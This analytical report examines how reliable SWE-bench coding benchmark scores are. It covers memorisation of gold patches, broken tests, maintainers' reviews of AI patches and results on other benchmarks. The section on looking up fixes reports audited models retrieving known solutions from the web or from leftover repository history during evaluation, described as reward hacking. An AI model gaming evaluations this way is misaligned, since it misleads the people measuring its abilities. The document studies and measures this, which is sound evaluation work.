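Easy tasks could produce the same pattern. The login fix adds two lines and the username fix changes two, which leaves little room for variation. Gemini's recital of the username issue includes the corrected line, so if the recital was accurate, Opus 4.6 only had to copy that line from the issue. Longer answers also have more chances to diverge, as Bjarnason and colleagues saw in their repeated runs. The identical patches took fewer than 260 tokens, and the varied ones took more than 1,000.

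Song reports that scores perfectly separate recalled solutions from reasoned ones, but used those same scores to sort the tasks into the two groups. Six of the nine tasks were in the sample because earlier evidence pointed to contamination or faulty tests. The method might help check a suspicion about a particular task, but this sample can't show how common recall is.

### Tasks whose fixes later disappeared

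Wu and colleagues divided the benchmark separately for each model. They called a task contaminated if its fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended, and clean if developers had rewritten that code by then. They checked the method on StarCoder2, an open model with known training data, where it identified 98% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. For most of the leading systems of 2025, 174 of the 500 tasks were clean.

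Without the contaminated tasks, the scores of the top ten leaderboard submissions fell by 5.2% to 11.8% overall, and by 20% to 29% on tasks estimated to take one to four hours. These are percentages of the original scores, so the 11.8% drop was 8.3 points, from 70.4% to 62.1%.

Some of the drop has nothing to do with memory, because the clean tasks are harder. One-to-four-hour tasks make up 14% of them, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. The published counts for each difficulty band show what a system would have scored on the clean tasks if its success rate in each band had stayed the same:

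| Submission | All 500 tasks | Expected on clean tasks from difficulty alone | Actual score on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed (smallest drop) | 78.8% | 76.3% | 74.7% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 (largest drop) | 70.4% | 67.3% | 62.1% |

After adjusting for difficulty, the drops are roughly 2 and 5 points. The results for one-to-four-hour tasks are based on at most 25 clean tasks. Trae's system solved 9 of those 25 and 10 of the 17 contaminated tasks, a gap of 23 points with a margin of error of about 30 points. The other nine submissions show similar gaps, but this adds little evidence because they attempted the same tasks.

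Even the drops of 2 and 5 points may not measure memory accurately. Code that developers later rewrote may be harder to repair, which would exaggerate the effect. But a "clean" fix may have stayed in the project for years before it disappeared, and its pull request is still public. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss fixes in older copies and doesn't cover written discussions. If models learned some of the clean fixes from these sources, the true effect of memory is larger.

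The effect also shrank over time. The best GPT-4 system's score fell from 22.4% to 12.9% on clean tasks, a relative drop of 42.5%, while the best systems using models released in 2025 lost between 5% and 15% of their scores. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models are better at solving unfamiliar bugs. The smaller losses also suggest that memory was not the main cause of the rise to about 80%, but the data stop in October 2025, when the top score was 78.8%.

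### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, less than two months after OpenAI called the benchmark contaminated. In the model's system card, Anthropic acknowledged some signs of memorization. In one task, the model wrote, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official patch and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

To estimate how much this mattered, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each submitted patch with the gold patch and assign a probability that the submitted patch was memorised. Anthropic told the model to ignore similarities any competent programmer would produce. It also ran a simpler check for copied comments. If any attempt by any model looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that task for all the models and recalculated the scores. It repeated this at every cutoff for the probability of memorisation.

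Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over Claude Opus 4.6 across the range of cutoffs, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 tasks remained. The main cutoff of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions and narrowed the lead by at most 3.5 points. On Verified, the lead was 13.1 points before any tasks were removed, so at least 9.6 remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, and added that the model also improved on internal benchmarks that are in no training data. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper introducing another coding benchmark, reports that Anthropic later screened Claude Opus 4.7's results for memorization too.

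The objection is that an imperfect detector can't support this conclusion, because a lead produced entirely by memorization would still survive at every cutoff if the detector missed many memorized patches. A programmer using the name kmdupr33 simulated such a case in *anthropic-error*. The simulated Opus 4.6 solves 80% of 500 tasks, and the simulated Mythos solves the same tasks and, from memory, about half of the rest. These extra passes get higher memorization scores, but the scores overlap with those of ordinary passes. Removing the 10% of tasks with the highest scores would reduce the lead only from 10 points to about 5.6.

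The logic is sound, but the simulated lead shrinks by over 40%, while the real one shrank by about a quarter at most. For memory to explain the whole of the real lead, the detector must be worse than the simulated one. Suppose that memory produced all *E* of the extra passes on *N* tasks, and that the filter removes a share *s* of those passes and a share *r* of all tasks. The remaining lead is then

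E(1 − s) / (N(1 − r))

With *E* = 65, *N* = 500 and *r* between 8% and 15%, a remaining lead of 9.6 points or more means that *s* is at most about 37%. The filter would have to miss at least about 63% of the memorized passes, even though Anthropic chose its setting to catch as many as possible.

A miss rate that high is possible. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect and reports no test of them on patches known to be memorised. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can remember how a fix works and write it differently, especially during a long run in which it revises its code many times. A model would need to remember little more than the function name `get_annotation` to pass the Pylint task that requires it.

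Anthropic's own chart also gives the critics some support. As Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. Anthropic accepts that this fits with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks that the older models couldn't solve.

The gains on internal benchmarks are better evidence against the objection, because memorised answers can't help there. However, the contamination analysis gives no figures for those gains. *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis, puts the model about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, but on average only a month or two ahead across many other good benchmarks. It names memorisation as a possible concern with the Pro result.

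Anthropic has shown that memorization that leaves visible traces in the code explains perhaps a quarter of the jump at most, but hidden memorization may explain some of the rest. It is hard to believe that memorization produced the entire jump, because the detector would have to be very poor and the gains on private tasks would need another explanation.

### Looking up the fix during a run

A model with access to the web can look up a fix instead of remembering it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which ones had passed. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs, and in leftover project history in 9%.

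Cursor then repeated the tests in a sealed environment, with no project history and no internet access except to install software packages. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Benchmark | Model | Usual environment | Sealed environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
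| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

On Pro, Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its passes, but it lost only 16% of its passes, or 14.1 points, in the sealed environment. It must have been able to solve most of the tasks without looking up the fix. The share of looked-up fixes is therefore a poor measure of how much lookups raise a score. The drop in the sealed environment is a better measure, though it may be slightly too large because the model also can't read documentation online, which any engineer would do.

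Cursor's products compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Jain uses the post to recommend benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But the published result also hurt Cursor, whose model had the largest drop on Pro. The size of the effect also depends on the instructions, since models tried to find the known fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

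Some models began looking for the fix after noticing that the bug was old. In one Multilingual task, based on an issue from 2019, the test machine had a newer version of the program in which the bug no longer occurred. The model inferred that the bug had already been fixed and searched for the solution. Opus 4.6 gained less than a point from lookups on either benchmark, so they seem to have become common in Anthropic's models only after February 2026. Lookups therefore distort comparisons between generations. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the usual environment but only 6.0 points higher in the sealed one, so lookups produced about 60% of the apparent progress.

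SWE-bench Verified had shown the same weakness before Cursor's audit. Song cites a report on the SWE-bench project's public page that the repositories given to models still contained later history, from which a model could get the gold patch. According to Jain, the SWE-bench team has since removed that history from its environments and did further cleaning in early 2026. Cursor's copies were made before the history was removed, and other testers may have kept old copies too.

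The repair also doesn't stop models from looking up solutions on the web, which was by far the more common source in Cursor's audit. Whoever runs the test has to block web access, as Epoch AI does.

### What this explains of the rise from 81% to 96%

The record rose by 15.1 points, or about 75 tasks, between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Known answers can explain this rise only if they helped the newer models more than the older ones. Opus 4.5 was one of the models that reproduced benchmark material in OpenAI's tests, and Chen and colleagues found that familiar names helped models that score far below 80%. Opus 4.5's score of 81% therefore already included some of the benefit.

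Anthropic made the only direct measurement of recall among the highest-scoring models, and attributes at most about 3.5 points of Mythos Preview's lead to visible memorisation. The measurement does not cover the final two-point rise from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.

Cursor did not test how much lookups raise scores on Verified. If they helped Opus 4.8 as much there as on Multilingual, its score without them would fall from 88.6% to 79.5%, slightly below Opus 4.6's score. This estimate is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the model had the same web access in the runs behind the 88.6%. The same adjustment also can't be applied to every company's models. Lookups added less than 4 points to GPT-5.5's score on Multilingual, and Cursor did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 96.2% on Verified in Vals AI's evaluation.

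The faulty tests provide a rough check on both figures. By the ceiling calculation above, a model at 96% passes about 31 more flawed tasks than GPT-5.2 did, which adds about 6 points to its score. Known answers probably explain some of those passes, but not necessarily all.

A reasonable estimate is that known answers supplied 3 to 9 of the 15 points. Visible memorization accounts for roughly 3 points, and Opus 4.8 gained 9 from lookups on Multilingual. Neither figure is a firm limit, because hidden recall and lookups could together account for more than 9 points, while a sealed run of Opus 5 might show almost no effect from lookups. Some of the rise is very likely real, since Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 6 points on Multilingual when it couldn't look anything up.

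Running Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 on the 500 tasks in the same sealed environment would measure the contribution of lookups directly.

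## Whether maintainers would accept the patches that pass

A project's maintainers may refuse to merge a patch even if it fixes the bug, passes sound tests and doesn't rely on a memorised answer. The patch might duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions, or make later changes harder. Hidden tests rarely catch these faults. In March 2026, METR published the most direct test of how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified, in which maintainers reviewed models' patches.

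### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, a tool for running Python tests. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from runs Epoch AI made before upgrading its scaffold, using five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the original mid-2024 version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

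The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and rated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR mixed in 47 randomly chosen original human fixes and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The same issue came up several times with different patches, but never twice in one batch, and the order had no measurable effect on the decisions.

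The review differed from normal practice in two ways. Maintainers usually expect a fix to include new tests, but METR told the reviewers to ignore missing tests because the models had not been asked to write any. The reviewers also had no *continuous integration* (the automatic tests and style checks that run on every pull request) because it would not work on such old copies of the code. They knew only that the patches had passed a test-based grader.

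The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests, and the other 31 appear to be the failed patches from the check for wrong rejections described earlier. The main analysis counts all failed patches as rejected.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Reviewers have different tastes, and a project's standards change over the years. Many of the rejections were probably over small matters, because the maintainers rated the human fixes, on average, as 90% of the way to a mergeable patch.

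METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its corrected score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test score needs no correction, because all the human fixes pass the hidden tests. If the same model passes the tests on 60% of the tasks, the gap between its test score and its corrected maintainer score is 10 points, compared with 26 before the correction.

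This correction assumes that reviewers judge model and human patches equally strictly. But a maintainer who recognised a fix from the project's own history might have accepted it more readily. In that case, 68% is too high and the corrected scores are too low. The 68% also has a margin of error of about 13 points, because it is based on only 47 human fixes, and METR's published error estimates don't include this uncertainty.

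### The size of the gap

After the correction, the models scored on average 24.2 points higher on the tests than with maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 68% raises the 95% margin of error from about 5 points to about 8, but the gap is still far too large to be due to chance.

Without the correction, the gap is 34.9 points. The two figures together reveal the averages behind them. If *T* is the average share of tasks on which a model passed the tests and *M* the share on which maintainers accepted its patch, then

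T − M = 34.9

T − M / 0.68 = 24.2

which gives a *T* of about 58% and an *M* of about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human fixes. The trade publication LeadDev reports that the rejection rate for passing patches ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on the model. After the correction, about 58% of passing patches count as acceptable. METR describes the remainder as roughly half, which is slightly harsher than its own averages suggest.

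Maintainer scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. By the same calculation, test scores rose about 28 points a year and corrected maintainer scores about 18. The difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so its 95% confidence interval includes zero, and METR calls this only weak evidence of slower growth.

METR got similar results with a looser definition of success, which counted a patch as good enough if maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard. Corrected scores were still only about half the test scores, so a few minor objections to nearly finished work can't explain the gap.

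### Why maintainers turned patches down

Some rejected patches did not solve the problem in the issue, and others solved it but broke something else. Better tests could have caught these mistakes, as the studies of weak tests found. The other recorded reasons for rejection were about code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards.

The mix of reasons changed from model to model:

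| Model | Patches that passed the tests | What maintainers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Lowest test score of the five |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable patches, but also more that failed to fix the issue |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptable patches; many more whose only fault was code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Code quality much worse than in the Claude models |
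| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly an improvement in code quality |

Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more of the 95 tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large gain, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the test score barely changed, but the code became more acceptable to maintainers. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were only two tasks apart on the tests, so anyone choosing between them by test score would have missed the difference that mattered most to the reviewers.

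### What the result depends on

The models had one attempt and received no feedback from reviewers. When a human contributor's pull request needs changes, the contributor usually revises and resubmits it after a reviewer comments, and the 47 human fixes had already been through that process in their projects. METR says that it did not compare models and people under equal conditions, and that better prompting could probably resolve many of the reviewers' complaints. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that, in ordinary projects, pull requests from coding agents succeed when the agent responds to specific feedback and moves towards what the reviewer wants.

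The 24 points therefore measure how much work is left after a model's first draft, but they don't show that models are incapable of doing that work. Whether models can do it matters more to someone who wants to know if a model can replace an engineer. The first draft still matters a great deal to a maintainer with a queue of pull requests, because each round of comments takes up the time the model was supposed to save.

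The lack of automatic checks could have affected the result in either direction. With a style checker, a model could have fixed some formatting faults before anyone reviewed the patch, but maintainers without one may have overlooked faults that it would have flagged. The instruction to ignore missing tests clearly favoured the models.

The choice of projects and models also matters, as METR's breakdown shows:

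| What the comparison includes | Gap in points (standard error) | How much slower maintainer scores rose, in points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, corrected | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, uncorrected | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that set a record, corrected | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, corrected | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
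| Sphinx only, corrected | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, corrected | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap is large in every row, but pytest's is more than twice scikit-learn's. Because one person reviewed all the pytest patches, it's impossible to say whether the project or the reviewer was stricter. Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark, is missing. METR checked that the models' test scores on the 95 tasks were close to their scores on all 500, which suggests that the sample is about as difficult as the full benchmark. The comparison doesn't show how strict Django's maintainers would be.

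The finding that the gap between test scores and maintainer scores grew is much more fragile. Restricting the comparison to record-setting models removes only GPT-5, yet it cuts the gap's growth from 9.6 points a year to 4.1, with a standard error three times as large as the estimate. GPT-5 came late in the period and had poor code quality, so it pulled down the end of the maintainers' trend line. In scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores. A forecaster can reasonably assume that test scores overstated how much of a model's work was ready to merge in 2025, but not that the overstatement was growing.

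### The claim that merge rates had stopped rising

The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?*, from Entropic Thoughts, drew a more drastic conclusion from the same data. Its author thought the merge rates looked as if they had risen once, in late 2024, and then stayed flat. The post compared three descriptions of the rates: a gentle upward slope, a single step, and no change.

The comparison used leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one model at a time, fits each description to the rest and uses it to predict the removed model's result. Predictions were compared by Brier score, here an average squared error, so lower is better. The constant did best at 0.0100, followed by the step at 0.0117 and the slope at 0.0129. The author concluded that models had not become better at programming for over a year.

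Five data points can't support that. The square roots of the three scores correspond to typical errors of about 11, 11 and 10 percentage points, which are nearly the same. The method also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage when the points are so unevenly spaced. Four of the five models came out within about seven months of each other in 2025. When the test removes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it must extend a line through those four to a date eight months before the earliest of them, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. Only one model came before the step, and removing that model leaves no evidence of the earlier level.

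The post is right that the data show no clear rise in merge rates between February and September 2025. But seven months is a short time, and the reasons for rejection suggest that the patches were changing in ways that may not show up in a count of merges. The author acknowledged hearing that newer models were much better, but said nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

### Evidence on newer models

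METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates, includes no repeat of the maintainer review through mid-November 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had a developer-reported score of 77.2%, and the record is now 96%. If maintainers would still accept 58% of passing patches, a score of 96% would correspond to about 56% under review. Nobody has shown that the 58% still holds, and it could easily have changed, since the models have changed so much in a year.

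*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared the code quality of older and newer models on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 tasks that both solved, Opus 4.6's patches were not consistently better than Sonnet 4's when checked with two programs that scan code for faults. A comparison of two DeepSeek models gave the same result.

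This is weak evidence that quality stood still. CodeQL, one of the programs, gave both Claude models the same result on 66 of the 71 tasks. The other five were too few for a statistically significant difference, even if one model had done better on all of them. CodeQL is also a doubtful substitute for a maintainer. By its measure, 50.5% of the human fixes added more problems than they removed, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches, yet the projects had accepted the human fixes. Opus 4.6 did typically change only three lines where Sonnet 4 changed six, which might matter to a reviewer.

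A more relevant attempt came from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites the maintainer study as one reason for building a benchmark that tests whether a project would merge the code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote *blocking criteria*, which a solution must meet or they would reject it. A patch that fails any of these scores zero, and one that meets them all earns credit for other qualities, such as style and readability.

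In one task, the model has to route every warning message in a C++ program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long message through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. This doesn't change the program's output, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes the function, for example to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made routing the whole message through the function a blocking criterion.

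Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. On FrontierCode it scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, and it led the other models on all three sets. The differences from its Verified score don't measure the same thing as the 24-point gap, because FrontierCode uses different, deliberately difficult tasks. A passing patch can also earn less than full credit, so the score understates the share of patches that met every blocking criterion. Fixed rules and language models grade the patches, and no maintainer reads each one. In a live review, the warning-message fault might have been fixed with one comment and a minute's work.

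FrontierCode scores have since risen. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores of 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1 of the benchmark. These are not directly comparable with the June figures, partly because version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, the two models scored 45.5% and 42.8%. The newsletter Latent.Space, whose writer helped with the project, says in *FrontierCode* (2026) that progress on one of the benchmark's three tiers of tasks accelerated hugely towards December 2025. If so, the improvement began just after the newest model in the maintainer study came out.

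The maintainers' criteria are specific enough to take seriously, even though Cognition sells a coding agent and so benefits from a benchmark that makes coding look unsolved. On hard tasks, the best models of late 2026 still often produce code that fails a demanding maintainer's written standards. It is unknown how often this happens on the small bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, but probably less often than in 2025.

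### Larger tasks and the time they save

An earlier, smaller review had already found a gap between passing tests and being fit to merge on longer tasks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects that had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The human fixes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The model passed the hidden tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 points. Staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none could be merged as they were.

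| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only four of the reviewed patches had passed. Zero acceptances out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 50%, so it doesn't conflict with the 39% in the later study. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, and they judged the patches against an existing human solution. But the lack of tests, which the 2026 study excused, was not decisive, because every patch had at least three of the five faults and would still have had at least two.

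A patch that a maintainer would reject can still save someone work. In the 2025 review, reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work had taken. For all 15 patches, the average was 42 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they exclude the time needed to read the patch and find its faults.

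METR has tested whether such savings make developers faster in practice by randomly allowing or banning AI on each task. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a second trial, METR (2026) reported that AI cut task times by 18% for developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both intervals include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. It is redesigning the trial.

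## How the same models score on other software tasks

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. On other benchmarks built from real software projects, its scores in the summer of 2026 ranged from 13% to 91%. These benchmarks differ from Verified in the size of the tasks, the programming language, the age of the code or how detailed the request is, and usually in several of these.

### SWE-bench Pro

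Scale AI, which sells training data and expert labor to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder successor to Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Anyone can see the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Scale keeps the tasks private, to check later for overfitting |
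| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories from start-ups | Scale keeps the code private but publishes scores |

The open-source projects use licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its code. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training models on the projects' code. The deterrent is only legal, because the code is as easy to download as Django's.

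SWE-bench Pro's tasks are much larger than Verified's. In 161 of the 500 Verified tasks, the fix changes only one or two lines. Pro leaves out such small fixes, and its average gold patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Scale limited each project to about 100 tasks so that none would dominate as Django does in Verified.

Scale had people rewrite each issue and add a list of requirements and the names of any functions the tests call, to make the tests fair for such large changes. In one task, the model has to make Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, fetch missing book details from Google Books. The requirements specify which function to write, which file to put it in and the exact form of a web address.

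Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drops to tests that reject valid solutions because their names differ from those in the tests. Some of the difference probably also comes from the guidance itself, because a list of required behaviors specifies what to build.

### Why the first scores were so low

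Scale AI's launch post for *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 23% on the public tasks, while most leading models scored over 70% on Verified. People still quote this contrast, but part of it arose because Scale ended each run after 50 turns or $2 of model use.

On Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, later runs allowed 250 turns and had no cost limit. In these runs, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 41.8%, up from 25.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%, up from 17.6%. In the earlier, limited runs, 73% of GPT-5's failures ended without a submitted patch, and an AI judge attributed nearly all of those to misuse of the tools.

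Vals AI measured GPT-5 at 69.0% on Verified, so the gap between the two benchmarks was about 43 points with the limits and 27 without them. A 27-point gap is still big, but it is much smaller than the gap in the launch figures.

### The rise to 80.3%

By June 2026, developers were reporting scores on Pro close to the best Verified scores at the end of 2025. The table combines developers' figures collected by R&D World (2026), a trade publication, with earlier scores reported by Anthropic. The GPT-5 score on Pro comes from Scale's run without the tight limits.

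| Model | Verified | Pro, public tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 41.8% | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 51.6% | 29.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 |

OpenAI reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the first score comes from one of Scale's limited runs and the second is a developer's own result. Measured from 41.8% instead, the rise is 38.5 points, still nearly twice the rise on Verified between the same two models.

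Scores on Pro and Verified also followed a similar pattern over time. Anthropic's scores on Pro rose by less than two points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, when scores on Verified were flat, and then by 24 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Faults specific to Verified are therefore less likely to explain the whole plateau, though Pro turned out to have faults of its own.

Cursor found that Opus 4.8 scored 14 points lower on Pro in a sealed environment, so lookups could have raised some of these scores. They probably added little to the 69.2% Anthropic reported, though, because Cursor's sealed score was higher, at 73.0%.

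### Two audits of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it stopped using Verified in February 2026. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of all 731. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI found tests that were too strict or checked too little, and prompts that left out things the tests required or pointed to the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*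 describes an Open Library task in which the prompt specified one space but the hidden test required two.

An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks warned against SWE-bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it. The most common fault it found was lenient tests. One task is to let users of a forum program register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so a patch could pass without making the change. In another task, the tests require a wrong answer because the project's developers had made a mistake that they later corrected.

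OpenAI found far fewer lenient tests than the independent audit did. Its engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and its agents in 4.1%. The filter may explain some of the difference, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts almost anything produces few failures. Claude, which did much of the analysis in the independent audit, may also have counted every untested detail as a fault.

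The high scores on Pro raise the same question as those on Verified. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, and in about 180 of them the main fault would make a correct solution fail. A model that failed those 180 and solved everything else would score about 75%. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least about 36 of them. It may have guessed well or had prior knowledge of the tasks, or the engineers may have judged the tasks too harshly.

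### Newly written tasks

*SWE-rebench*, from the cloud computing company Nebius, introduces a benchmark that continually collects recent tasks from public repositories to avoid old, familiar fixes. Nebius runs models with a fixed scaffold and marks any score for which some tasks are older than the model.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on the February 2026 batch of SWE-rebench (2026), which had 57 tasks from 46 repositories. This was the highest score on that batch, but about 15 points below the model's score on Verified. The model scored 52.9% on the January batch, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*.

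| Model | January batch | February batch | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 65.3% | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | 17.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 20.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 20.7 |

Between January and February, the tasks changed, and Nebius removed a limit of 80 steps and began to supply the names of functions that the tests call in some tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 28 points below its Verified score in January and 15 points below it in February. The model was the same in both months, so the drop from Verified does not measure contamination alone.

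Small batches add to the uncertainty. SWE-rebench gives Opus 4.6 a standard error of 0.66 points, but that covers only the variation between its five runs. The model solved 34 of the 57 tasks in every run and 17 in none, so its score depends mostly on which tasks are in the batch. The margin of error is about 12 points when the choice of tasks is included.

### Other programming languages

Kabir, a programmer who worked with the SWE-bench team, used the original collection method to build SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of them with SWE-agent, compared with 63% of the Verified tasks.

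The size of the fixes can't explain much of this drop. The median gold patch changes 10 lines, no more than a typical fix in Verified. Results varied widely by language, from 29% for C and C++ to 58% for Rust, even though the Rust fixes were longer on average. With only about 43 tasks per language, each figure has a margin of error of around 14 points. Kabir also had no human estimates of difficulty to compare.

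The models of early 2025 probably had an advantage in Python, since developers had tuned both models and scaffolds to it. That advantage later shrank. In Cursor's sealed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.1% on Multilingual, less than five points below its reported Verified score, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.0%, less than seven points below its reported Verified score. The skills needed for a high Verified score seem to carry over fairly well to small, well-described bugs in other languages.

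### Private company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) reports results for ten tasks from private codebases that Specific Labs licensed from companies. Each model attempted every task eight times. The models ran in their developers' own coding products, except GLM 5.3, which ran in Claude Code.

One task begins with a complaint that a billing service is sending invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some want an outside tax service to calculate it from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The model must handle all these cases, choose between the test and live versions of the tax service for each account, and report the sale to that service once the customer has paid. A mistake in any part could make the whole attempt fail.

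Claude Fable 5.1 did best, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 96.2% on Verified at Vals AI, came last of the eight with 16.2%.

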